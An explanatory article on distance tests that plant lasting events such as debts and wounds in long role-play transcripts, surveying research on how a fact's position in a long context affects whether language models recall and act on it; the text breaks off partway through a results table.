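# Distance tests for planted consequences in long role-play transcripts

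## What does a distance test of planted consequences measure?

A distance test is an experiment on language models that tell stories. In a role-play, a player and a model take turns writing. The player decides what one character does, and the model narrates the world and speaks for everyone else in it. The tester takes the transcript, or written record, of a role-play and adds an event that should have lasting effects, such as a debt, a wound or a betrayal. The model then continues the story from a later point where that event should matter. The tester runs the same scene again with the event nearer or farther back to find out whether the model loses the event because of its position in a long text or tends to let harms lapse regardless of position. The test is also called distance ablation. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient and leaves the rest alone.

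Suppose that early in a merchant's adventure, the player's character borrows 200 silver from a moneylender and does not pay it back. The character is also stabbed in the right hand, and a travelling companion sells the character to bandits. The story then moves on to an escape, a sea voyage and a long quarrel over the price of salt. Many turns later, the merchant runs into the moneylender, has to draw a bow, and meets the old companion, who asks to be trusted again.

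Each of the three early misfortunes is a *planted event*, an event with lasting consequences that the tester writes into the transcript. Its *test scene* is the later turn in which it ought to change what happens. The voyage and the salt are *filler*, the story text before, between or around the event and its test scene. If the moneylender demands his silver, the event shows *carry-through*, which means it has its proper effect in the model's continuation. If he pours wine and asks about the voyage, the debt has *lapsed*, meaning that it has no effect, or too weak an effect, though nothing in the story resolved it. A good story may well have him forgive the debt by tearing up the note in front of the merchant, and that is not a lapse. A *judge*, a person or a second model that scores the continuation against a written rule, decides whether a debt was resolved or lapsed.

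Such lapses spoil the game for players. Latitude, the company behind the text adventure AI Dungeon, acknowledges in *All About the Memory System* that a player's choices become meaningless if the AI forgets them after a few thousand tokens.

### How a chat model reads a story

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Latitude estimates about four characters per token in AI Dungeon's *What are tokens?*, and a University of New Mexico teaching page gives an average of three-quarters of an English word per token. A merchant's adventure of 300 exchanges, at 200 words each, is therefore 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens.

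The *context window* is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle at once, including its reply. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists sizes of up to a million tokens, depending on the Claude model. According to the same page, the input at each turn is the whole conversation so far plus the player's new message, and the model's reply is added to the input for the next turn. In this basic arrangement, nothing else carries over. At turn 300 the model reads the whole transcript again from turn 1, and its only record of the knife wound is the words that describe it at some position in that text.

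Depth and distance describe where a planted event sits in a transcript. *Depth* is how far into the transcript the event occurs, as a share of the transcript's length. *Distance* is the number of tokens or turns between the event and the test scene. When the test scene comes at the very end of a transcript of length L, an event at depth d is at a distance of about (1 − d) × L. For example, a wound 8,000 tokens into an 80,000-token adventure has a depth of 10% and a distance of 72,000 tokens. At the same depth in a 10,000-token adventure, the distance is only 9,000 tokens. Moving an event within a transcript of fixed length changes both measures, but they are not interchangeable.

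### Four explanations for a lapse

Suppose the merchant draws the bow and shoots accurately, and the model doesn't mention the wounded hand. The simplest explanation is that the text the model received no longer included the wound. An 80,000-token story would fit easily into the largest context windows, but longer inputs cost more, and products often send less than the model could take. AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* describes how the game divides the space. Instructions, a plot summary and a few other required items go in first. The program then fills about half of the remaining space with the story, starting with the newest action and working backwards until that half is full. If the context holds 8,000 tokens and the required items take 2,000, about 3,000 are left for the story, enough for roughly the last eleven of the merchant's 300 exchanges.

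To substitute for the missing text, the game stores a short summary of every six actions and, when space is short, retrieves the summaries most similar in meaning to the player's latest action. It is unclear whether "I draw my bow" would retrieve a summary about a stabbing. Other systems condense everything at once. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Compaction*, a summary replaces the older messages once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens. If the summary includes the merchant's escape from the bandits but omits the wounded hand, the player can still scroll up and read about the wound, but the model cannot.

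How much damage such cuts can do is visible in *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a memory system for long fiction. One version of the system wrote out its whole record of the story, about 57,000 tokens in the median case, for a reader model that accepted about 3,000. The cut left roughly the first three chapters. Of 101 questions that this version got wrong and a version with targeted retrieval got right, 84 concerned facts that the record held and the cut removed. Only 2 concerned facts missing from the record altogether. (Here the late chapters went, not the early ones, so it is not safe to assume that a system always drops the oldest text.)

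Another possibility is a *position effect*, in which the supplied text includes the wound, but at a point where the model makes poorer use of any information. If so, the model would also make poorer use of a recipe or a street name in the same place.

Or the model may be able to recall the wound and still not use it. A *recall question* checks for this by asking the model directly about the planted event ("Which of the merchant's hands is injured?") in a separate copy of the conversation. A model can answer correctly there and still have the injured merchant make a perfect shot in the story. Similar gaps occur in related tasks. In *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a character model that was given exactly the memories it needed used them in only about half of the test scenes.

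The remaining explanation, which doesn't involve memory, is that the model may have a *softening tendency*, meaning that it tends to let harms lapse or shrink even when they are recent. Such a model would have the moneylender pour wine even if he had lent the silver ten minutes earlier. One hint of this tendency elsewhere is the "preference for favorable outcomes" that *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday life, mentions from its preliminary runs.

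More than one of these can be true of the same model, and the last two are easily confused because a model that softens harms may answer every recall question perfectly. To separate them, the tester checks whether the model fails only on harms. This requires a *matched event*, a neutral or welcome event as vivid and specific as the harmful one. For example, instead of taking a knife in the right hand, the merchant might receive a healer's charm that steadies it. If the charm improves the shot but the wound, planted at the same point in the transcript, has no effect, then a general failure to use old information is a poor explanation.

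### Why one long chat cannot decide

After an evening with the merchant, a player has one transcript, in which the wound came at turn 12 and the clean shot at turn 300. All four explanations predict that shot. The transcript has only one length and the event only one depth and one distance, and the event was a harm, so the player can't tell which of these made the difference.

The story also changes as the turns add up. If the voyage took three months, the hand may have healed, in which case the shot is not a lapse. A story that has run for 300 turns is also more complicated than one that has run for 20, with more people, promises and injuries to keep track of. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI systems, raises the same problem about long-text tests in general, where the effect of length is hard to isolate if the task gets harder as the input gets longer.

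Asking the model afterwards is of limited help. If the player objects that the merchant's hand was hurt, the model will probably apologise and rewrite the scene with a trembling bow. This shows that the model could still access the wound, which counts against the idea that it was missing from the model's text, at least if the player named no details. But it doesn't explain why the model left the wound out. The objection also stays in the transcript and reminds the model of the wound in every later scene, which is why recall questions are asked in a separate copy.

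To vary the distance, the tester prepares several versions of the transcript that differ, as nearly as possible, only in where the knife wound occurs: five turns before the bow scene in one, fifty in another, and nearly three hundred in a third. The model continues each version many times, because its replies vary from run to run. If the wound lapses in 60% of the continuations at every distance, a softening tendency or a general failure to use what the model can recall is a more likely main cause than the wound's place in the text. If it lapses in 5% at five turns and 60% at three hundred, place matters a great deal, and a *reminder condition*, in which the tester restates the planted event just before the test scene, should restore most of the lost carry-through.

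Unlike the player, the tester also controls the input. A tester who sends the full transcript straight to the model, with no app trimming or summarising it, knows that the wound was in the input. If the model then fails to account for the wound, missing text cannot be the reason. The result also describes the model itself, not any particular product built on it. A game that cuts its history at eleven exchanges will lose wounds that the bare model would have kept.

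### From needles to consequences

The idea of moving one item through a long text comes from needle-in-a-haystack tests. In the original version, the tester hides a single fact (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. Greg Kamradt ran this test on GPT-4 in 2023 and charted the results in *LLM Context Length Testing*. Kamradt used 15 depths from top to bottom and 15 document lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, giving 225 combinations, with two runs for the longer documents. Recall began to degrade in long documents when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down. A companion test of Claude 2.1 used 35 depths and 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens, with the depths spaced more closely towards the top and bottom.

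Both models are long out of date, and newer ones find such needles easily. The grid is still useful because it turns "the model forgets things in long texts" into separate measurements, each at a known depth and length. A distance test uses the grid for the same reason.

The main difference between a planted consequence and a needle is that nobody asks for the planted consequence. In a needle test, the model can tell from the question that there is something to find and roughly what it is. In the original version, the question also shares words with the needle, as Chroma notes. The merchant's player types only that the merchant draws the bow. That sentence doesn't mention the hand, the knife or the injury, so the model has to make the connection unprompted while writing a scene that would read well without it. A planted consequence is also harder to score, because a needle has one right answer,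 whereas a wounded hand can spoil a shot, slow it, make it hurt, or lead the merchant to hand the bow to somebody else.

Researchers have studied unasked-for consequences in stories, though over very short distances. Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) wrote 21 short stories about everyday activities for *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*. In each story, one event makes a later one possible. In a baking story, for example, someone gets cake decorations and later adds star-shaped sprinkles. The first event was present, explicitly negated or missing, and an average of 74 words separated it from the second. Human readers slowed down at the sprinkles when the story had ruled out decorations, but not when it had never mentioned them.

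For the models, the researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context: −log P(word | story so far). Larger models of the time, such as GPT-3, assigned higher surprisal to the sprinkles after the negation than after the ordinary version, which resembles the human result. But no model assigned them lower surprisal when the story didn't mention decorations than when it had ruled them out. In the baking story, GPT-3's average surprisal was 20.31 with the decorations present, 27.98 with the negation and 27.94 with no mention, so the negation added almost nothing there beyond the absence of a helpful earlier mention. A distance test therefore needs a version with no wound at all. Otherwise a missed shot might look like carry-through when the model would have had the merchant miss anyway.

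The closest long-distance test is *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants. A user mentions something in passing, such as a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other matters, then writes a harmless-looking line such as "I've arrived." The model should bring up the cello without being asked. The filler can stretch the conversation to 100,000 tokens, and a matched recall question on the same conversation checks whether the model can still retrieve the fact. It usually can, even when it gives no warning. This design has most of what a test of the merchant's wound needs. But *TriggerBench* tests helpful reminders rather than story continuations, and it does not compare harmful events with equally vivid welcome ones, so it cannot detect a tendency to soften harmful consequences.

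*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests narrator models in interactive stories where a player pushes against the established facts for up to 100 turns. Other models keep a ledger of those facts and check each reply for conflicts. The facts enter the ledger at the start or whenever the story produces them, not at depths chosen by the tester. A narrator can also fail to mention an old wound without contradicting anything.

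No published study appears to plant a harmful event at controlled distances in a role-play transcript and measure how the model continues unprompted. Part of the reason may be what the field measures. According to *ArcANE* (2026), benchmarks for role-playing models mostly treat a character as a fixed identity to reproduce, not as someone whose behaviour shifts as events accumulate. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 papers on characters run by language models. It found that 31% of the systems had any long-term memory and that few of the papers quantified long-term consistency.

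## How does the place of a fact in a long context affect its use?

Most evidence on position comes from tests that ask a model a question and vary where the answer appears in a long text. In 2023, models often missed answers in the middle. Large models tested in 2026 lose only two or three points there when the rest of the text is unrelated, but several still fail badly when it resembles the task. These tests all ask for the fact directly, so they show whether a model can use a fact from a given place, but not whether it will do so unprompted, as a role-play requires.

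### The U-shaped curve of 2023

The best-known measurement comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In the main task, a model received a real Google query and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search program chose the most relevant passages without the answer as plausible distractors. The researchers changed only the position of the answer passage and counted correct replies over 2,655 questions.

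When given 20 passages, or about 2,900 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly if the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% if it was in the tenth and 63.2% if it was in the last. Plotted by position, these scores form a U. The advantage of the beginning is called *primacy* and that of the end *recency*, terms from the psychology of memory, because people who hear a list tend to remember its first and last items best. With no passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.1% from what it had learned in training, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages. Given only the passage with the answer, it scored 88.3%.

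Even then, the depth of the U varied between models. Claude-1.3, an Anthropic model, scored between 55.9% and 60.1% at all five positions. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest used facts best at the end of the text, while the two larger ones used them best at both ends.

A second task replaced ordinary language with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. The model had to return the partner of one identifier, which required only a search for an exact match. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position. When Liu and colleagues put the request before the list as well as after it, the same model scored 100%, though this change did little for the Wikipedia task. Models of this type process text from left to right, so without the early request they process every pair before reading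 which one to look up. Similarly, in a role-play, the model processes the knife wound long before the merchant's player announces the bow shot at the end.

### Smaller gaps in larger models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, reported a similar test on models with between 1.7 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They placed the answer document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20 and asked 500 questions in each language. Their measure is the gap between the best and the worst position,

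Δ = max(e₁, …, e₅) − min(e₁, …, e₅),

where each e is the percentage of correct answers at one of the five positions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, the same calculation gives 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points. In the newer test, the English gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Other languages were less even. In Arabic, both of the DeepSeek models in the test had gaps of more than 6 points.

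A gap of 2 points is very small. Because Δ is the best of five scores minus the worst, chance variation alone would make it positive. But most of the models did slightly better when the fact was near either end of the context than when it was in the middle. Chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern in so many models, so there is probably still a faint U-shaped effect.

The effect of position is weaker still in thinking models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position, although they tested thinking mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek. They also examined 65 questions on which one of these, DeepSeek-V3.2, did better with thinking than without. In about 38% of them, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it had not picked out the most relevant document. The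 extra reasoning seems to help a model compare candidate documents.

The drop from 22 points to 2 is partly due to easier filler, though. Li and colleagues drew their 19 irrelevant documents at random, which made them easier to tell apart from the relevant one, whereas the 2023 test used passages on related subjects found by a search program. Liu's team also tried random passages and found that accuracy rose for every model but was still lower when the relevant document was in the middle.

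### When the filler resembles the task

The Context Rot Evaluation, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, shows how much rivals can matter. They gave nine models a school mathematics problem inside a long text and varied three things independently. The problem came either in the middle of the text or at the very end. The text was about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or prose from Wikipedia and news articles. Each combination used 50 problems.

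Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the longest setting, first for a problem at the end and then for a problem in the middle.

| Model | Worked solutions as filler | Unanswered problems as filler | Ordinary prose as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
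| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | no result |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | no result |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | no result |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | no result |

MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when a problem was placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions to other problems, but nothing when the surrounding text was news articles. The loss among worked solutions was smaller in shorter texts, at 12 points for 8,000 tokens and 24 for 32,000. Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, lost about 30 points even in ordinary prose, so the presence of other problems does not explain all of its loss.

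The wrong answers also support this. Among the five older models (the first five in the table), 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the correct answer to a filler problem. For a problem at the end, the share was 22%, and much of that was coincidence, since school problems often have small whole numbers as answers. In the 8,000-token test with worked solutions, every wrong answer Qwen gave matched the answer to the last filler problem, whose solution came just before the model's reply.

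The four newer models, at the bottom of the table, mostly handled worked solutions well, but unanswered problems lowered all four models' scores by 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length. With 50 problems per score, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the smallest of these drops would be weak evidence on its own. But scores were lower in the middle in all twelve comparisons.

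Zhang and colleagues concede that their results with this filler may reflect interference from rival questions as much as position, so these figures are not the rate at which models lose facts. In the Wikipedia test, the question stayed at the end and the fact moved. Here, the task itself moved, and a model given many unanswered problems may not settle on the right one to solve. A role-play model rarely faces that confusion, because the player's latest action always comes last, but it does face rival facts. If the merchant has borrowed from three people and hurt himself twice, the story around the moneylender's 200 silver resembles a page of similar problems more than a news article. Nobody has tested whether the interference carries over, but filler about salt prices could make the debt seem easier to recall than it would be in a busy plot.

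The same experiments also tested a kind of reminder by leaving the problem in the middle of the text and adding a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models came within 4 points of their usual score with the problem at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the copy restored MiMo-v2-Flash completely and Kimi k2.5 almost completely, but Qwen still fell 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12. The recovery was not due only to the copy's position, since two copies in the middle of the 8,000-token text, with none at the end, raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%. A reminder makes information more recent, repeats it and makes it stand out, and any of these effects may explain the improvement.

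### Facts planted in fiction

Among recent experiments on position, *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) uses the filler most like a role-play. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili condensed Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about 2 million tokens, to ten lengths for each model, from a tenth of its context window to all of it. At each length, they inserted a paragraph of invented facts about the characters at ten depths. Each model then answered 30 questions. Some were about facts stated in the story, some about conclusions that followed from the facts, and some about things the story did not contain.

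The effect of depth differed widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more than 98% of the stated facts correctly, with almost no difference between depths. GPT-5 mini averaged 96% but dipped to about 80% at the halfway point. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the earlier U-shaped curve, and its success at drawing conclusions fell to nearly 50% in the middle. All the models were tested on the same novels and the same kinds of questions, so a curve measured on one model is a poor guide to another. Except for DeepSeek-V3.2, these were the small, cheap models in their makers' ranges, and the larger ones may well do better.

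The researchers also reran every test with an instruction not to make anything up and to answer "not mentioned" where the story gave no basis for an answer. With the context window full, GPT-5 mini's score on stated facts fell from 89% to 72%. The facts were still in the text, but the model had become more willing to answer that they were missing. A scorer who looked only at the answers would have mistaken this for worse memory.

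### How full the context window is

Some long-text studies have found a weak middle and others have not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that researchers were comparing the wrong lengths. A text of 8,000 tokens fills one model's window completely and barely occupies another's. They therefore measure relative input length,

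L_rel = L_input / L_max,

the length of the input divided by the size of the window. The merchant's 80,000-token adventure has a relative length of about 0.6 in a window of 128,000 tokens and 0.08 in a window of a million.

They placed a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and computed three scores from the accuracy at each place:

- primacy intensity = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle
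- recency intensity = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle
- lost-in-the-middle intensity = the sum of the two, if both are above zero; otherwise 0

For GPT-3.5-Turbo's results with 20 Wikipedia passages, primacy intensity would be 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points, recency intensity 63.2 − 53.8 = 9.4, and lost-in-the-middle intensity 31.4. The last score can mislead because it drops to zero when the beginning is as bad as the middle, even if the end is still far better than both.

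The experiments covered six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the input took up no more than about half of the window, accuracy was lowest for passages in the middle. Beyond that point, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for those at the end stayed high. Accuracy then rose the closer a passage was to the end, so an effect of being in the middle had given way to the effect that a distance test looks for. If this held for a role-play model, a wound in the merchant's first scene would be in a favourable place in a million-token window and in the worst place in a 128,000-token one.

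The half-window rule does not fit all the evidence. In the 2023 experiments, 20 passages filled about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but only about 18% of the extended version's. The two versions scored within half a point of each other at every position, although under the rule the standard version should have shown a much weaker primacy effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 99% on stated facts across all depths with its million-token window filled with text by Balzac, so its accuracy could hardly have varied with depth. Relative length is worth recording, but half a window is not a reliable threshold for every model.

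The team also asked at which step a fact's position affects the answer. They paired each reasoning question with a retrieval question about a fact it depended on. For example, a passage might say that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, and the retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian. When a model got the retrieval question right, it also got the reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the retrieval question wrong, it got the reasoning question right 35% to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on two-choice questions.

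When Veseli and colleagues counted only the cases where retrieval succeeded, most of the position effect in reasoning disappeared. For some models, including Mistral-Small-24B, the curve became almost flat. Facts in the middle of the context were mainly harder to find, and a model that found them could reason about them nearly as well as facts in other positions.

This is evidence from sorting answers after the event, and it has some soft spots. A lucky guess counts as successful retrieval, and the retrieval question covers only part of what the reasoning question needs. The cases in which retrieval succeeded might also have been easier in some other way, although the team built the items to be equally complex. Still, the result gives a distance test something definite to look for. If place matters because the model cannot find the wound, then the effect of place should shrink among the runs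 in which the model answers the recall question correctly. (Whether a model that remembers the wound then acts on it unprompted is a different question, and these experiments did not ask it.)

### Length without position

Longer inputs can hurt a model's performance even if the fact it needs is easy to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025) tested this by splitting short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into the information and the question, and putting up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word.

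The open model Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error at 30,000 tokens, as many as when the problems were short. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%, so it used the information less well even though it could retrieve it.

The essays might still have distracted it, and the information was now farther from the question. The researchers dealt with these possibilities in turn:

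- They replaced the essays with blank space. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restated all of this correctly and then concluded that it could not work out x3. At 30,000 spaces, both open models in the study, Llama and a Mistral model of similar size, did worse on every type of problem, by at least 7 points.
- They blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, so that only the gap in position remained. At 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 86.1% to 66.5% and Mistral's from 64.5% to 49.4%.
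- They moved the information next to the question and put the blank space in front of both. The distance was now the same at every length, but the scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

The last of these is the clearest evidence that length itself has an effect, because neither distracting text nor distance can explain it. The hidden-filler version kept the distance between the information and the question, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from that of length.

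A simple remedy tested by Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only what it recited. On school mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

The effect may be much weaker in larger models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, added up numbers perfectly at every length but lost 7 points on school mathematics with 30,000 blank tokens. Google's Gemini 2.0 improved by about 6 points on the same problems. The researchers did not measure how well these models could recite their inputs, since some refused, so "despite perfect retrieval" describes only the two small open models. Even a possible effect of length complicates a distance test. Adding sea voyages to move the merchant's wound farther back also makes the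 transcript longer, and either change could spoil the bow scene. This is one reason to vary length separately from position.

### Several facts, far apart

So far, the needed information has mostly been in one place, but consequences in a story often depend on information from several places. The moneylender's behaviour might follow from the loan in one scene, a threat in another and a broken promise in a third.

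*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongPiBench, a test that varies where relevant facts appear in a long context and how far apart they are. In one task, a model receives a long table of people and has to list the ten from a given country. The researchers either kept the ten rows together and moved the block through 16 positions, or spread the rows out in 16 steps, from side by side to evenly spaced through the whole table. They ran the experiments at a length of 32,000 tokens.

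Moving the block of rows made little difference to the stronger models. GPT-4o mini found between 96% and 100% of the rows wherever the block was, and Gemini 1.5 Flash found at least 99.5%. Spreading the rows out lowered scores more. Between side-by-side rows and the widest spacing, GPT-4o mini's score dropped from 100% to 80%, Gemini's from 100% to 82.5%, and Claude Haiku's from 100% to 64%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

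The size of the steps helps to interpret this. The gap between neighbouring rows is

(L / (n − 1)) × ((l − 1) / (N − 1)),

where L is the length of the text, n the number of relevant rows, l the current step and N the number of steps. With 32,000 tokens, ten rows and 16 steps, the first gap comes to about 240 tokens and the last to about 3,600. Claude Haiku lost 26 of its 36 points at the first gap. GPT-4o mini lost 15.5 of its 20. For these two models, then, most of the damage came from breaking up the block, and making the gaps fifteen times wider added comparatively little. That may be because a model that finds one row in a block has practically found the other nine. Gemini declined more gradually, and in a programming task the scores jumped up and down with no clear pattern.

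The Balzac experiments also tested scattered facts and found larger effects, but on weaker evidence. GPT-5 mini got 10 out of 10 stated facts right when most of them were near the beginning and end of the story, and 0 out of 10 when most were near the middle. Each figure comes from a single set of ten questions that the model answered together, so one bad reply could account for the zero. The arrangement also changed both the position and the spacing of the facts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that dispersal itself does harm, because Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned badly even when the facts were near the two ends. This is suggestive, but LongPiBench separates the two influences better by moving a block of facts as a whole and then spreading the facts apart.

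A planted event with details spread across several scenes is therefore a different test from one described in a single passage. If the first scene mentions a loan and a scene 40 turns later gives the repayment date, the model may find both facts and still fail to combine them.

### Why the middle may be weak to begin with

Two theories from 2026 trace the U to the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes in information from itself and earlier positions but never from later ones, a restriction called causal masking. Each position also carries its own previous contents forward through a shortcut called the residual connection.

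A toy case with four tokens and two layers shows how these parts can produce a U shape. Suppose first that there are no shortcuts and that every position averages itself and everything before it. After one layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1, position 3 is one third, and position 4 is one quarter. After the second layer, the last position is 52% token 1, 27% token 2, 15% token 3 and 6% token 4. Token 1 has the largest share because the first layer mixes it into every later position, and each of those positions passes it on again in the second.

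With the shortcut added, each position keeps half of its own contents and takes the other half from the average. The last position then consists of 26% token 1, 19% token 2, 16% token 3 and 39% token 4. Token 4 gains because the shortcut preserves it, while tokens 2 and 3 have neither this advantage nor token 1's.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out for long texts and many layers. Let x be the place of a token, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, and H the number of layers. Without shortcuts, the token's influence on the final position is proportional to

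(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

If each layer simply averages over the earlier words, a one-layer network gives every position the same influence on the output. With more layers, influence climbs steeply towards the beginning of the context, and the residual connections, which let information skip layers, add a separate spike at the very end. Averaging is a fair description of an untrained network because it has not yet learned which earlier words matter. In an untrained 24-layer network of the Qwen2 type, the measured influence of each position followed the prediction almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the component that encodes word order made practically no difference.

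Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply a similar idea to trained models. They estimate the balance between the shortcut and the incoming information from the model itself, and let it differ from layer to layer. They also show that an encoding of word order that favours nearby words strengthens recency. An earlier theory left out the shortcuts and implied that all influence would eventually collapse onto the first token, which does not happen in real models. Over 30 combinations of models and texts, the new theory cut the average mismatch with measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match.

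Neither theory shows that a trained model must miss facts in the middle. Both concern influence, roughly how much the network's final state changes when an input token changes, and a model can answer a question correctly even if the average token around the answer has little influence. Training can also teach the network to pick out a few important words wherever they are. Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that the bias is insurmountable or that influence measures retrieval accuracy. In the trained version of the same small Qwen2 network, the U remained but had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, which suggests that training had added other routes for influence. The nearly level scores of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 on the 20-document test are compatible with both theories, provided that the few tokens that hold the answer still affect the network's final state.

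## Can a model remember an event and still not act on it?

Yes. In several tests from 2026, models answered almost every direct question about an earlier fact but often failed to use it unprompted when they should have. The size of this gap depends on the model, how clearly the later scene points back to the fact, and what else the model has to do at that moment. Nearly all of this evidence comes from assistants, and none of it compares harms with equally vivid good news.

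### Two kinds of remembering

Psychologists distinguish *retrospective memory*, which is recalling the past when asked, from *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something at the right time. Someone who can recite a shopping list but forgets to stop at the shop has had a lapse in prospective memory only. In the merchant's case, "Which hand is injured?" tests retrospective memory, and the bow scene tests prospective memory.

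*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a memory system for assistants, borrows a four-step account of prospective remembering: forming an intention, keeping it, recognising when to begin, and carrying it out. A recall question checks only whether the model has kept the information. The analogy with stories is a little loose. The moneylender intends to collect his silver, but the merchant's wounded hand is a fact with no intention behind it, and the model has to work out when it matters.

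The simplest tests use instructions. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule, such as ending with an exact phrase or using no commas, and added unrelated tasks to the same message. Adding five arithmetic problems cut the share of replies that obeyed the rule by 17 to 20 percentage points. Compliance fell most for rules that applied only once, at the end of the reply. With a single arithmetic problem, compliance with the closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for the other two models, while the models almost always obeyed the ban on commas. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. If the pattern carries over to stories, a model may be more likely to overlook a debt that matters only when the moneylender appears than a missing leg, which affects every scene.

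When Mittal also put the rule under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end of the message, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. That was often higher than with no added task, probably because the new template left out the writing task that originally came with the rule, so the model had less to do. The reminder probably helped, but this comparison overstates its effect.

### Action fades while recall holds

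*TriggerBench*, the test with the cello in the taxi, gives the model no instruction to remember. Zhang and colleagues call the passing remark the constraint and the later, harmless-looking line the trigger. In another of their 488 scenarios, the constraint is that the user is about to share a screen with a client, and the trigger is that the presentation is over and the user is going to open a banking website. A judge decides whether the model warned the user to stop sharing the screen.

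Two checks keep the scenarios fair. GPT-4.1 had to give the right warning when it saw only the constraint and the trigger, which shows that the two can be connected. It also had to fail in five attempts when it saw the trigger alone, which shows that common sense is not enough to produce the warning.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly at every length up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted warnings fell from above 90% to below 40%. The rate for Qwen3-235B, an open model that reasons in writing before it replies, fell from 96% to 44%.

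The high starting figures come from conversations cut down to the constraint and the trigger, after the first of the two checks had removed scenarios that were too hard in that form. On the ordinary dialogues, which average about 2,500 tokens, GPT-4o gave the warning in 63% of cases (a figure that also includes some coding scenarios). Roughly half of the fall therefore happened within the first few thousand tokens, far short of the model's context limit.

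Newer models do much better. The table below shows the percentage of correct replies. The first column of results is for the plain trigger. In the second, the user adds an unrelated request to the trigger, such as a question about how long rent payments take to clear. In the third, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the model should not mention it.

| Model | Length in tokens | Plain trigger | Trigger with extra request | Problem already resolved |
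|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,500 | 63 | 22 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,500 | 73 | 37 | 77 |
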